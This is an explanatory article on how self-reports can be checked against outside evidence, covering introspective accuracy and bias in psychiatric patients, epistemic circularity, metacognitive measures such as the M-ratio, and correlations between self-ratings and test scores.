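# Can self-report check the reporter? Introspective accuracy, introspective bias and lack of insight

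## What it takes to check a self-report

A self-report is what a person says about their own abilities, symptoms, reasons, behaviour or states of mind. Doctors use self-reports to find out where a patient hurts, psychologists collect them by questionnaire, and pollsters depend on them. Other people can observe some of what a person reports, such as how many words from a list they remembered. Other things seem open only to the person speaking, who knows them by introspection, meaning whatever process people use to form beliefs about their own minds. Researchers have recently begun to study the self-reports of language models, the programs behind AI chatbots, which readily describe their own reasoning when asked.

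People often don't know when their self-reports are wrong. Asking them how well they can judge the matter doesn't solve this, because the answer is another self-report, and someone with impaired judgement has to use that same judgement to assess it. For example, some patients who cannot move an arm after a stroke sincerely deny it, a condition called anosognosia. Checking a self-report therefore requires a measure obtained independently of it, such as a test, a record, an observation or another person's rating.

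### Four kinds of report

How good an outside measure is available depends on what the person is reporting.

Confidence in a single answer is the easiest self-report to check. Suppose a student answers a quiz question and says she is 80% sure. We can use the answer key to check whether she was right, but we can't tell from one right or wrong answer whether 80% was the right number. For that we need many answers given with the same confidence. If she is 80% sure of each of a hundred answers, about eighty should be correct.

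An overall rating of an ability ("my memory is about average") can also be checked against outside measures, but these are less exact. The person may have daily life in mind while the test uses word lists. Another person's rating may be less accurate than the self-rating it is meant to check. Harvey and Pinkham (2015), in *Impaired self-assessment in schizophrenia*, describe a comparison of six scales for rating patients' everyday functioning against tests of what the patients could actually do. Patients' own ratings did not correlate with performance on any of the scales, while clinicians' ratings did on four. The article calls the ratings of friends and relatives "almost shocking in their lack of validity".

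A person's stated reason for an action is harder to check. If a shopper says she chose the blue coat because it was better made, there is no record of her real reason to compare with her answer. An experimenter can randomly vary a suspected influence, such as where the coat hangs, and see whether people's choices shift. If they do and nobody mentions the position, the explanations leave something out. But this outside measure shows only that position affected choices on average, so any one shopper may still have chosen for exactly the reason she gave.

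That leaves descriptions of present experience ("the pain is dull", "I saw only a blur"). In *Consciousness Under the Spotlight*, Jimenez, Prieto and colleagues (2025) describe an imaginary "consciousness-meter" that would let an observer read off a person's experience, and they point out that nobody has one or can yet see how to build one. Researchers measure performance instead. In 1884, Charles Sanders Peirce and Joseph Jastrow tested themselves by applying a light pressure to a finger and then a slightly stronger or weaker one. They rated how clearly one pressure seemed stronger on a scale from 0 to 3, with 0 for no preference, and then had to choose one even if their rating was 0. Even when they reported no awareness of a difference, they chose correctly well over half the time.

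People who say they noticed no difference between two things, but choose correctly when forced to pick, may have sensed the difference unconsciously. They may also have felt something faint and not thought it worth calling a feeling. Each observer sets their own threshold for saying "yes, I noticed that" and can change it mid-session, which Jimenez and colleagues call the problem of the response criterion. Many researchers therefore dropped the reports and kept only the forced choice. But this method assumes that being able to tell two things apart is the same as being aware of the difference, which is what the experiment was meant to test.

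### Accuracy, bias, and one phrase with two meanings

Harvey and Pinkham use *introspective accuracy* to mean how closely people's judgements of their own abilities and performance match other evidence. The term covers small judgements, such as whether one remembered all the words on a list, and large ones, such as whether one could do a certain job. Low accuracy can mean either overestimating or underestimating oneself. JR, one of their cases, is 28 and has not worked since high school. He describes his cognitive abilities as average and would like to be a certified public accountant, but he scores at or below the first percentile on a thorough assessment. LM, another case, is 48 and once managed an auto parts store. He thinks his skills have decayed too far for any job and asks for an Alzheimer's assessment, but tests suggest he is qualified for several positions, including his last one.

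Both men have poor introspective accuracy. Later work by the same researchers and others calls the direction of the error *introspective bias*. It is positive when people overestimate themselves, as JR does, and negative when they underestimate themselves, as LM does.

Suppose five people rate themselves, and their ratings differ from the outside measure by +2, +1, 0, −1 and −2. The mean error is (2 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 2) / 5 = 1.2 if the signs are ignored, but 0 if they are kept, because the errors cancel. A summary that gave only the second figure would be right to call the group unbiased, but it would be rather misleading, because four of the five people are wrong about themselves.

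In *Relationships between Sleep Quality, Introspective Accuracy, and Confidence*, Springfield, Pinkham and colleagues (2024) gave 178 people with schizophrenia, schizoaffective disorder or bipolar disorder with psychotic features two emotion recognition tasks. After every item they asked, "Do you think you answered correctly?" The number of yeses is the self-reported score. Subtracting the actual score gives the bias, and dropping the sign gives "absolute value IA", which, despite its name, rises as accuracy gets worse. On the task with 21 items, the average gap was about 6.1 points in the schizoaffective group and 4.0 in the bipolar group. Poorer sleep was associated with underestimation in people with schizophrenia and with overestimation in people with schizoaffective disorder, a contrast that the unsigned score alone would have hidden. However, the analysis was exploratory, and the researchers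 did not correct for the number of correlations they ran.

One of Springfield and colleagues' tests seems weaker than it looks. They compared each group's mean absolute gap with zero, found it reliably larger, and took this as a sign of impairment. But an average of absolute values exceeds zero if anyone makes any error, and healthy people make such errors all the time. The study had no healthy group for comparison. The differences between diagnoses are stronger evidence.

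"Introspective accuracy" also has a second meaning. Fleming and colleagues (2010), who studied volunteers' confidence in their visual judgements, used it for how well a person tells their own correct answers from their errors. A person can do perfectly on one measure and badly on the other. Suppose a woman gets 14 of 21 items right and says "yes, correct" 14 times, to seven of her right answers and all seven of her wrong ones. The gap between her estimated and actual scores is 0, which is perfect in the clinical sense, but her answers are more likely to be right when she doesn't endorse them. Now suppose a man is right half the time, and is 90% confident whenever he is right and 80% confident whenever he is wrong. He badly overestimates himself, but his confidence perfectly separates his right answers from his wrong ones. *Metacognitive sensitivity* is the better name for what Fleming and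 colleagues measured, and it leaves "introspective accuracy" free for the clinical meaning.

### Asking a source about itself

Thomas Reid, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, thought it ridiculous to try to find out whether a man is honest by asking him. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* explains that the man would say yes whether or not he was honest. A clinician who asks JR whether he judges his own abilities well is in much the same position, although Harvey and Pinkham's patients are not liars.

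The modern discussion starts from Alston's *Epistemic Circularity* (1986). An argument is epistemically circular when it defends the reliability of a source of belief with premises that come from that source. Alston's main example is sense perception. If you say there is a goldfinch outside the window, I can check by looking. Many such checks could give eyesight an excellent track record, but every entry in the record would depend on somebody's eyesight. Checking against a photograph would too, because somebody has to look at the photograph. The claim that eyesight is reliable never appears among the premises, so the argument doesn't have the form "p, therefore p", but the person making it takes that claim for granted in practice each time they trust their eyes. Alston calls a source *basic* if any otherwise good argument for its reliability has to use premises drawn from it, and he finds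 it plausible that introspection is basic, along with perception, memory and reasoning.

How cheap such a track record can be is clear from an example that the philosopher Jonathan Vogel published in 2000. Roxanne has no idea whether her fuel gauge works. On Monday it reads "full", so she believes that the tank is full, and she notes that the gauge got it right. She does the same every day. By the tenth day the gauge has a perfect record, and she concludes that it is reliable. Philosophers call this *bootstrapping*, and nearly all of them agree that something is wrong with it. (The gauge in the story does in fact work. Roxanne just hasn't found that out.)

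Roxanne's mistake is hard to locate. *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?* (Barnett, 2013) points out that if a gauge with five possible readings gave them at random, it would be right ten days running only about once in ten million tries. If Roxanne were entitled to each day's entry, she could hardly avoid concluding that the gauge is reliable. Barnett answers that she was never entitled to the entries, because she shouldn't have believed even the first reading without some prior reason to trust the gauge. He adds that the exercise doesn't test the gauge, since Roxanne would count any reading as a success. A patient who vouches for her memory by recalling all the times it has served her well is doing something similar, since she can't count the occasions she has forgotten.

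Asking a source directly whether it is reliable is a little different, because the answer could have been no. Barnett works this out with an island of knights, who always answer correctly, and fools, who answer at random. A visitor named Carol meets an islander, A, who is equally likely to be either. If A tells her that another islander is a knight (also even odds beforehand), Carol should believe it with probability 3/4, because A has a one-half chance of being a knight, who is sure to be right, and a one-half chance of being a fool, who is right half the time. If A says that A himself is a knight, the figure is lower. Knights always say this and fools say it half the time, so

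$$P(\text{knight} \mid \text{says "knight"}) = \frac{\tfrac12 \times 1}{\tfrac12 \times 1 + \tfrac12 \times \tfrac12} = \frac{2}{3}.$$

So an islander's endorsement of himself is some evidence here, but weaker evidence than his endorsement of someone else, because a fool who is wrong about himself can be wrong only by claiming to be a knight.

Barnett considers a source that is equally likely to be 100%, 50% or 0% reliable, where 0% means always wrong. If the source claims to be perfectly reliable, the claim supports the first and last possibilities equally, since a source that is always wrong would also make it. The probabilities go from one third each to 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, and the source's expected reliability stays at one half. On the narrow question of whether their judgement is sound, people who are unaware of a deficit behave much like the source that is always wrong.

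The standard reply is that every source of belief faces the same problem. Alston argues that if people had to prove each source reliable before trusting it, they would either argue in a circle or never finish, and no belief would be justified. He thinks that a person can be justified in believing their eyes without first having justified the belief that eyes are reliable. On that view a circular argument can justify its conclusion, though it can't persuade someone who doubts the source, because that person won't grant the premises. *Reliabilism, bootstrapping, and epistemic circularity* (2013) lists accepting circular reasoning, and arguing that it does less harm than people suppose, as one of two options for philosophers who tie justification to reliability. *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?* argues that Alston's tolerance has worse consequences than even he thought. In a later book,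 quoted by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alston conceded that the same defence is available to crystal-ball gazing, because *if* gazing is reliable, a track record compiled by gazing will show that it is. Since any source can be defended this way, the defence doesn't help us decide which ones to trust.

The reply seems right about knowledge in general, but it helps very little with JR. A clinician who questions one patient's self-assessment isn't questioning perception or arithmetic, so she can rely on both when she tests him. Alston accepts that people can show some sources to be reliable by relying on others. By his own definition, a person's sense of how good their memory is doesn't look like a basic source, because an argument for or against its reliability can rest entirely on test scores. Descriptions of present experience come much closer to being basic, so the circularity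 is a problem for checking them.

Whether a self-report needs checking before it is trusted may also depend on who is relying on it. Barnett suggests that people may not need prior grounds for trusting their own faculties, but do need them for believing an outside source. JR has little choice but to start from his own judgement. His clinician receives that judgement as testimony, so she can ask for evidence that it is reliable.

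### Reports as instrument readings

The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini has proposed a way for scientists to use self-reports without assuming they are accurate. A scientist can treat the reporter as a measuring instrument and the report as a reading. A thermometer can measure temperature without understanding heat. Investigators can use public methods to find out whether its readings follow the temperature, under what conditions they stop doing so, and how large the errors are.

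Introspective bias and introspective accuracy help show how a self-report can be corrected. If five people all overrate themselves by 2 points, subtracting 2 from each rating removes the error. If their errors are +2, +1, 0, −1 and −2, subtracting a constant won't help, and the average size of the errors stays at 1.2 until somebody finds a variable that predicts who errs in which direction. Harvey and Pinkham offer several candidates. People with schizophrenia tend to overestimate their functioning if they report no depression, have psychotic symptoms or have never held a job, and to underestimate it if they are severely depressed. (JR scored 4 on a standard depression questionnaire and LM scored 18.) Harvey and Pinkham advise clinicians to adjust their interpretation of a self-report for factors like these. But these adjustments are based on group tendencies, so they will sometimes make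 an individual's accurate report less accurate.

Calibration requires a standard. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has argued that reports of current experience are much less trustworthy than most people assume, even when healthy people give them carefully and in good conditions. One of his examples is peripheral vision. Many people say that they see a wide area clearly, but if they stare straight ahead while someone slowly brings a playing card in from the side, they are often surprised at how close to the centre it has to come before they can name it.

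It is unclear what the card demonstrates, because strictly it measures only the ability to identify a card, and someone could still insist that the edge of the scene *looked* clear. The example is persuasive largely because people take back what they said a minute earlier. That is good evidence that at least one of their two reports was false, but it doesn't show which one, so it doesn't provide a standard for checking such reports. Piccinini's proposal therefore works well for ratings of memory or skill. For reports of experience, it works only as far as researchers can agree on what to compare the reports with, and the century of argument over results like Peirce and Jastrow's suggests that such agreement is limited.

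### How far an answer should move the listener

The circularity argument can be expressed as a matter of degree, using the *likelihood ratio*. This is how often people in one condition give a certain answer, divided by how often people in the other condition give it. If the ratio is 1, the answer should not change the listener's opinion.

All the figures from here on are illustrative. Suppose a clinic has 1,000 patients, of whom 300 are unaware of some deficit in their judgement and 700 judge themselves soundly. When the clinician asks, 95% of the patients in each group say "my judgement is sound". The likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.95 = 1, so the chance that a patient who gives this answer is unaware is still 30%, as it was before the clinician asked. Most of the patients who say it are right, which may be why the answer is so reassuring.

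Now the clinician gives a test that flags 80% of the unaware patients and wrongly flags 10% of the rest:

| | Unaware | Aware | Chance that a patient in this row is unaware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says "my judgement is sound" | 285 | 665 | 30% |
| Test flags the patient | 240 | 70 | 77% |
| Test does not flag the patient | 60 | 630 | 9% |

The test misses 60 people, but it is still informative because its results differ between the two groups, unlike the patients' answers.

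In this example an admission would be uninformative too, since 5% of each group say that their judgement is *not* sound. Admissions become informative when people who lack the problem rarely claim to have it. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 patients have a memory deficit and only 20% of them say so, while 1% of the other 700 say the same. There are then 60 true admissions and 7 false ones, so a patient who admits to a deficit has about a 90% probability of having one. A denial lowers the probability only from 30% to about 26%, because nearly everybody denies having a deficit. On the island of knights and fools, an admission is conclusive, because a knight never says that he is a fool. An admission is also evidence of awareness, since a patient who correctly reports her memory loss is, to that extent, aware of it.

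But all of this depends on the rate of false admissions, and people do make them, as LM shows. If 10% of the unimpaired patients claimed a deficit, because they were depressed or worried or because a benefit payment depended on it, there would be 70 false admissions and 60 true ones. The share of admissions that were true would fall from 90% to 46%.

A clinician without an outside measure can check a self-report for consistency. She might ask the same question a month later, or ask for a general rating and then for particular incidents. If a man calls his memory excellent and then describes leaving the stove on twice in a week, something in his account needs correcting. Consistent answers are less informative, because a settled false belief also produces them. Harvey and Pinkham report, for example, that people with schizophrenia describe a burden of illness that fits the level of disability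 they describe, so they are evidently not answering at random, yet their reports do not correlate with what clinicians observe.

Repetition can also make the evidence seem stronger than it is. Suppose that 90% of aware patients and 75% of unaware ones say that their judgement is sound, so the answer is weak evidence of awareness. Hearing it once lowers the chance that the patient is unaware from 30% to about 26%. Hearing it ten times would lower that chance to below 7% if the answers were independent. But all ten come from the same belief, so after the first one the clinician learns mainly that the patient still holds it.

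## Confidence judgements measured trial by trial

Researchers who study confidence ask a person hundreds of different questions, each with a known answer, and after every response they ask how sure the person is.

Fleming, Ryu and colleagues (2014) used a typical task in *Domain-specific impairment in metacognitive accuracy following anterior prefrontal lesions*. Two circles filled with dots appear on a screen for 0.7 seconds. One contains 50 dots and the other slightly more or fewer. The participant presses a key to say which has more, then rates her confidence by moving a marker along a scale from 1 (low) to 6 (high). Nobody tells her whether she was right. She completes 200 of these rounds, called trials. The computer removes a dot from the difference after two correct answers in a row and adds one after each error. This kept all participants close to 65% correct, so differences in confidence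 could not simply come from some people finding the task easier.

### From ratings to the M-ratio

Suppose a participant gets 140 of 200 trials right. She gives a high confidence rating to 98 of her 140 correct answers (70%) and to 18 of her 60 errors (30%). Her ratings therefore help distinguish her correct answers from her errors. They would not help if she had given high ratings to 70% of her errors as well.

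The gap between those two percentages is a poor measure because it depends on how freely she uses the top of the scale. A shy participant who rates nearly everything low can show only a small gap, however much she privately notices. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, separate the general tendency to give high or low ratings, which they call *metacognitive bias*, from metacognitive sensitivity. Simple correlations between confidence and accuracy mix the two.

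Calibration is how closely people's confidence matches their accuracy. If people state their confidence as a percentage, a researcher can plot the share of correct answers at each level of confidence. With perfect calibration, this confidence-accuracy curve follows the diagonal, and a curve below the diagonal shows overconfidence. Good calibration doesn't guarantee good sensitivity, or the reverse. Calibration isn't defined for ratings on a scale from 1 to 6, because a rating of 4 doesn't correspond to any particular chance of being right.

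One way to measure sensitivity is to repeatedly draw one correct answer and one error at random and count how often the correct answer has the higher confidence rating, with ties counting as half. If confidence is unrelated to accuracy, this happens 50% of the time. This measure is called AUC2, the area under the "type 2" curve, where "type 1" refers to the task itself and "type 2" to judgements about one's answers. In theory, a general tendency towards high or low ratings doesn't affect AUC2, but the difficulty of the task does, because someone who is guessing can't tell which of her answers are correct.

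To deal with this, researchers need a measure of first-order performance, and they take it from *signal detection theory*. The theory assumes that each pair of circles produces a noisy internal impression of which side has more dots. Over many trials, the impressions form one bell curve when the left circle has more and another when the right one does. The distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, is called *d′* ("d-prime"). It is estimated as

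$$d' = z(H) - z(F),$$

where *H* is how often the person answers "left" when the left circle has more, *F* is how often she answers "left" when the right one does, and *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. If *H* is 84% and *F* is 16%, then *d′* is 1 − (−1) = 2, and she is right 84% of the time. Now suppose she starts favouring the left, so that *H* rises to 98% and *F* to 50%. She is now right only 74% of the time, but *d′* is still about 2, because she can tell the circles apart as well as before.

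The theory also predicts how good her confidence could be. An ideal rater would be sure when the impression was far from the dividing line between "left" and "right", and unsure when it was close. For any value of *d′* we can calculate how well such ratings would separate correct answers from errors. *Meta-d′* runs the calculation backwards. It is the *d′* that an ideal rater would need in order to produce confidence ratings as informative as the ones this person gave. Dividing by her actual *d′* gives the *M-ratio*, the usual measure of metacognitive efficiency:

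$$\text{M-ratio} = \frac{\text{meta-}d'}{d'}.$$

Ruth and Tom are two imaginary participants. The last two rows assume the standard model, a fine-grained rating scale and no bias toward either side.

| | Ruth | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| *d′* | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Answers correct | 84% | 69% |
| Meta-*d′* | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| M-ratio | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| A correct answer gets a higher rating than an error | 69% | 65% |
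| The same, for an ideal rater with this *d′* | 80% | 66% |

Ruth's confidence ratings distinguish her correct answers from her errors better than Tom's do in absolute terms. If a colleague had time to recheck only a few answers, her ratings would be the better guide to which ones. But Tom's ratings are almost as good as his weak grasp of the task allows, while Ruth's are well below what her grasp of it would support. The M-ratio is useful to a researcher who wants to know whether an injury has damaged self-monitoring in particular, but anyone deciding whether to act on a single answer needs the absolute figures.

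A person's M-ratio falls if some of the evidence behind a decision is lost when they judge that decision. As Fleming and Lau acknowledge, it also falls if the person's standard for "sure" drifts from trial to trial. Their reading of an M-ratio of 0.7 as a 30% loss of evidence therefore now looks too confident.

### How well the measures work

In *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, Rahnev (2025) compared 17 measures using six datasets of two-choice perceptual tasks from the public Confidence Database. Five are raw measures: meta-*d′*, AUC2, two correlations between confidence and accuracy, and the average confidence on correct answers minus the average on errors. Ten more compare a raw measure with the value that signal detection theory predicts, either as a ratio, such as the M-ratio, or as a difference. The other two, *meta-noise* and *meta-uncertainty*,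 come from explicit models of how confidence gets corrupted.

First, Rahnev deliberately corrupted 2%, 4% or 6% of the trials, lowering the confidence rating by one point where the answer was right and raising it by one where the answer was wrong. Any valid measure should then fall, and all 17 did. In the dataset with 3,000 trials per person, average meta-*d′* fell from 1.14 to 0.98 with 2% of trials corrupted, 0.84 with 4% and 0.72 with 6%. To compare precision, he divided each measure's fall by how much it normally varied between batches of uncorrupted trials. With 2% of trials corrupted, the average fall was 0.35 standard deviations in batches of 50 trials and 1.04 in batches of 400. Most measures were about equally precise, but meta-uncertainty was much noisier.

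Passing this test shows only that the measures respond to the link between confidence and accuracy, which is built into their formulas. A weak link could still come from either poor self-knowledge or careless use of the rating scale.

The measures differed more in how far they depended on task performance. All five raw measures rose by 1.3 to 3 standard deviations from the hardest to the easiest condition. Dividing by the predicted value removed most of this dependence, though the M-ratio fell slightly on easier tasks (−0.18). Subtracting it overcorrected, so people seemed to monitor themselves distinctly worse when the task was easy. Guggenmos (2021), in *Measuring metacognitive performance*, had already found a small decline in the M-ratio with rising *d′* in a much larger part of the same database, which held 6,912 people. He also found some implausible individual scores. Among people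 with at least 400 trials, 2.4% had negative M-ratios, which would mean that they were more confident when they were wrong, and 4% had ratios above 1.5. In studies with fewer than 200 trials per person, these figures were 4% and 10%.

The most troubling results concern reliability. Rahnev first computed each person's score separately from odd-numbered and even-numbered trials and correlated the two. This *split-half reliability* averaged 0.86 with 100 trials and 0.97 with 400, where 1 would be perfect agreement. With 50 trials it was only 0.42. (That jump is larger than it should be. By the standard formula, doubling the length of a test with a reliability of 0.42 raises it to about 0.60, so the exact cut-off of 100 trials deserves some caution.)

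He then compared scores from different days. The *test-retest reliability* of the M-ratio was 0.23 with 100 trials and 0.42 with 400. None of the measures that adjust for task performance reached 0.5. The raw measures reached as high as 0.75, but they depend heavily on *d′*, which was also stable (0.84), so some or all of their stability may come from stable task performance. Average confidence had a reliability above 0.86 however few trials he used.

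These test-retest figures come from one dataset of 70 people tested online over six days. Half of them received feedback after every trial, which may have changed how they used the scale. Fleming's (2023) review, *Metacognition and Confidence*, cites older studies and describes the reliability of metacognitive efficiency as "moderate". Guggenmos's paper has "test-retest reliability" in its title but reports split-half figures for real participants, so it can't settle the question.

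If Rahnev's figures are roughly right, a single session can't establish that someone is a good introspector. If scores follow a bell curve and we select people whose M-ratio is above average today, a reliability of 0.42 means that about 64% of them would be above average on another day, compared with 50% by chance. With 100 trials, the figure would be about 57%. For average confidence, it would be about 83%, so it makes much more sense to call someone a confident person than a good introspector. The M-ratio can still show differences between groups, where individual fluctuations average out, or between conditions in a single experiment. The high split-half figures also suggest that a score describes that day's performance reasonably well, even if the next day's performance is different.

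Rahnev still recommends the M-ratio as a default, because no alternative is clearly better. He advises researchers to collect at least 400 trials per person when studying individual differences, to use fairly easy tasks, and to check results with more than one measure.

### When confidence and accuracy come apart

Most changes that make a task easier raise both accuracy and confidence. In many experiments, easier items make people more confident in their correct answers and less confident in their errors, so confidence separates the two better. On very hard items it separates them poorly, so it is a poor guide to which of those answers to check.

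Mixing easy and hard items makes confidence look more informative. A student who is sure of the easy questions on an exam and unsure of the hard ones will be right more often when she is sure. But someone else who knew which questions were hard could make much the same predictions about her answers without any access to her mind. Rahnev recommends using a single level of difficulty, partly because mixing several inflates the M-ratio.

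Sometimes a change raises confidence without raising accuracy, or even while lowering it. *Confidence-accuracy dissociations in perceptual decision making* (Rahnev, 2026) describes what may be the first example, which the psychologist Endel Tulving reported in 1981. Participants studied a series of pictures, then saw pairs and had to pick the picture they had studied from each. In some pairs the wrong picture closely resembled the right one. In others it resembled a different picture from the study list. Participants were more accurate but less confident when the two pictures in a pair were alike. Perhaps the similarity made the choice feel close, even though participants had the information they needed to make it.

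Researchers have since published well over 50 studies of such dissociations in perception. In one, participants saw two overlaid striped patterns, one tilted left and one tilted right, and judged which had the stronger contrast. Raising the contrast of both made people more confident but no more accurate. In a study of memory, people predicted that they would remember words in a larger font better, but font size barely affected how many they recalled.

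A popular but incomplete explanation is that people base their confidence on the evidence for the option they chose and ignore the evidence against it. That would explain the striped patterns, because raising both contrasts strengthens the evidence for whichever option the person picks. But Rahnev shows by simulation that it can't explain everything. When the task changes from comparing circles with 100 and 80 dots to comparing circles with 100 and 99, accuracy falls from 83% to 52%, given a plausible amount of noise. If confidence depended only on the apparent number of dots in the chosen circle, the share of high-confidence answers would rise from 27% to 43%, whereas real people become less confident on the harder pair. A rival explanation, *variance neglect*, is that some changes make internal impressions both stronger and noisier, and people don't allow enough for the extra noise. No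 single mechanism seems likely to account for all the dissociations.

Confidence can also carry over from one trial to the next. An easy trial makes people more confident, but not more accurate, on the next one, even if it involves a different task. In another experiment, researchers falsely told people during training that they had done better or worse than others, which changed their confidence in a later test but not their accuracy. Magnetic stimulation of the visual cortex has reduced people's *d′* while raising their confidence.

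These findings show that something irrelevant can change a person's confidence. An experimenter who knows the answers and controls the conditions can detect this, but the participant, who does neither, just feels more or less sure. The findings don't show that confidence is usually worthless. Rahnev notes that dissociations are rare and often only moderate in size, and some kinds of experiment, such as those that manipulate attention, have produced contradictory results.

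A 2019 study gave people feedback on their confidence over two weeks and reported that their metacognitive efficiency improved, even on a memory task they had not trained on. A later team suspected that the study's incentives and rating scales had distorted the result, and found no real improvement under tighter controls. According to Fleming, the incentives seem mainly to have changed how participants communicated their confidence. That could still help a listener, but it wouldn't mean that participants had become better at noticing their own errors.

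### Betting instead of saying

Perhaps people know more about their own accuracy than they manage to put into words. To test this, researchers ask them to bet.

In *Implicit manifestation of prospective metacognition in betting choices enhances its efficiency*, Nagamura, Onishi and colleagues (2025) ran an online experiment and analysed data from 204 people. On each trial, participants heard a sequence of seven tones, waited three seconds, then heard a second sequence and said whether it matched the first. Before the second sequence, one group said whether they remembered the first. The other group chose between two bets, one that gave one point for a correct answer with no penalty for an error, and one that gave two points for a correct answer but took away one for an error. The groups were about equally accurate, but the bets had a higher M-ratio than the statements. Later confidence ratings,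 which both groups gave in the same way, also had a higher M-ratio in the betting group.

The result is suggestive, but the bets are a strange guide to what people believed. If the chance of being right is *p*, the safe bet earns *p* points on average and the risky one earns

$$2p - (1 - p) = 3p - 1,$$

which is larger whenever *p* is above one half. Someone guessing between two equally likely answers is right half the time, so even a complete guesser loses nothing on average by taking the risky bet. A player interested only in points would therefore take it every time, and her bets would contain no information about her confidence. The experimenters told people not to stick to one option, so the safe bets may reflect obedience or dislike of losing points as well as doubt. Each person also completed only 72 trials, fewer than the 100 that Rahnev recommends as a minimum. Nagamura and colleagues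 used a statistical model that pools information across people. This helps with group averages, but the estimated size of the effect was still very uncertain.

Other evidence suggests that bets and stated confidence may not measure the same thing. Fleming's review describes experiments in which autistic participants had lower metacognitive sensitivity when they stated their confidence but not when they gambled. Stated confidence also correlated with skill at working out what other people think, while gambling didn't. One possible reason is that a gamble doesn't always require a belief about oneself. For example, an animal that declines to bet on a faint picture may be responding to the faintness, without any belief about how well it can see.

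### One ability or several?

If people had a single ability to monitor their own minds, testing it with a visual task, such as judging dots, would also show how far to trust what they say about their memory. Fleming, Ryu and colleagues tested whether brain damage could impair people's monitoring of either vision or memory without impairing the other.

They tested seven patients with damage to the anterior prefrontal cortex, at the very front of the brain, after surgery for tumours or epilepsy. For comparison they tested eleven patients with damage to the temporal lobe, at the side of the brain, and nineteen healthy people. Besides judging dots, everyone studied lists of 50 words and then picked out the studied word from each of 200 pairs, rating their confidence each time. The groups didn't differ reliably in accuracy or average confidence on either task. Their average M-ratios were as follows:

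| Group | Dots | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Anterior prefrontal damage | 0.46 | 1.04 |
| Temporal lobe damage | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Healthy | 0.88 | 1.09 |

The prefrontal patients were about as good at judging dots as anybody else, and about as confident overall. But their confidence in each dot judgement had little relation to whether it was correct, even though their confidence followed their accuracy normally on the memory task. Comparing a patient's average confidence with their average score would not have revealed this problem.

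Seven patients is a small group, and some of their injuries extended beyond the anterior prefrontal cortex. Judging one's own perception may also be harder than judging one's own memory, in which case damage to a system shared by both would show up there first. The best answer to that objection would be damage that impairs judgements of memory but spares judgements of perception. Fleming's review reports a similar pattern, though from a different experiment with healthy people, in which magnetic stimulation of the precuneus, a region further back in the brain, made confidence about memory less efficient but left confidence about perception alone. Kwok, Cai and Buckley (2019), in *Mnemonic Introspection in Macaques Is Dependent on Superior Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex*, link a prefrontal area to the monitoring of memory in monkeys, so a division that gives perception to the front of the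 brain and memory to regions further back is probably too simple.

In healthy people, researchers have mostly looked for a single ability by testing whether those with high efficiency on one task also have high efficiency on another. Results have conflicted. Lee, Ruby and colleagues (2018), in *Cross-Domain Association in Metacognitive Efficiency Depends on First-Order Task Types*, point out that one study that found a correlation between vision and memory used the same two-choice format for both, while another that found no correlation used different formats. Mazancieux, Fleming and colleagues (2020), in *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?*, suspected that earlier studies had been too small. They gave four two-choice tasks to 181 people, and Fleming, in his review, lists their study among those that found a correlation across domains. He adds that such correlations are often weak and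 variable, and that shared habits in using the rating scale may explain some of them.

Morales and colleagues (2018), in *Domain-General and Domain-Specific Patterns of Activity Supporting Metacognition in Human Prefrontal Cortex*, found that the same people had higher metacognitive efficiency for memory than for perception, and took this as a sign of limits specific to each domain. On its own, this is weak evidence against a shared ability, because such an ability could help with both tasks even if people do better at one. General fitness, for example, helps with both running and swimming, though most people run faster than they swim.

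The poor test-retest reliability of the M-ratio makes weak correlations between tasks hard to interpret. If two tasks each have a reliability of 0.42, and people do them on different days, their scores will correlate at only about 0.42 even if both depend on the same stable ability. A small study could easily miss a correlation of that size. People probably use some of the same monitoring ability across tasks, with each kind of task adding limits of its own, but nobody has measured well how much each contributes. *Metacognitive sensitivity and symptoms of mental disorder*, a meta-analysis, cites a review that found the evidence for a general ability inconclusive.

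The evidence for carry-over between tasks is stronger for average confidence than for skill at spotting one's own errors. A woman who sounds sure of her judgements about dots will probably sound sure about words too, but how well she spots her errors with dots is a much less certain guide to how well she spots them with words.

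## Overall self-ratings compared with tests and with other people's ratings

Outside the laboratory, people tend to rate their abilities overall, saying that they are good with numbers or that their memory is about average, and seldom say how sure they are of a single answer. Researchers can collect these overall ratings from many people and correlate them with test scores. The correlation, *r*, is 1 if the ratings rise exactly in step with the scores and 0 if the two are unrelated.

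Zell and Krizan (2014), in *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?*, combined 22 meta-analyses and found an average correlation of 0.29 between people's ratings of their own abilities and their measured performance. If ratings and scores both follow bell curves, about 59% of the people who score above the median also rate themselves above it, compared with 50% by chance.

The average correlation varied a lot between abilities. It was 0.63 for skill in a foreign language (72% by the same calculation), 0.15 for memory, and only 0.09 for nonverbal skills such as reading other people's expressions. Zell and Krizan suggest that feedback explains much of this variation. A language learner soon notices when people don't understand her, but someone who wrongly believes a liar may never find out.

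Self-ratings also correlated more strongly with performance when they were about a specific task (0.28, against 0.18 for broad ratings), when the task was familiar (0.32, against 0.26 for unfamiliar tasks) and when it was simple (0.32, against 0.20 for complex tasks). Whether people rated themselves before or after the test made almost no difference. Zell and Krizan did not test any of these differences statistically, and the figures for familiarity and complexity come from only two meta-analyses each.

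They also report that self-ratings agree better with objectively scored tests (0.30) than with supervisors' or teachers' judgements (0.22). This difference depends entirely on one of the four results in the objective group, the one for language. The other three average about 0.19.

Later estimates of the overall correlation are much the same. *The capability to align estimated performance with actual performance*, which pools studies of many kinds of task, gives 0.32. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2024), which covers only intelligence, gives 0.30 from 115 samples and 36,833 people. In that analysis, people judged their numerical ability most accurately, perhaps because tasks like splitting a bill provide quick feedback, and students judged themselves more accurately than the general public did. But there was no sign that people judged their general intelligence less accurately than their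 verbal or spatial ability, so specific questions may not always produce more accurate self-ratings.

A correlation doesn't measure introspective bias, because it would stay the same if everybody added 20 points to their self-rating. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* cites a study in which women underestimated their IQ by more than six points, although their ratings correlated with their scores about as strongly as men's did.

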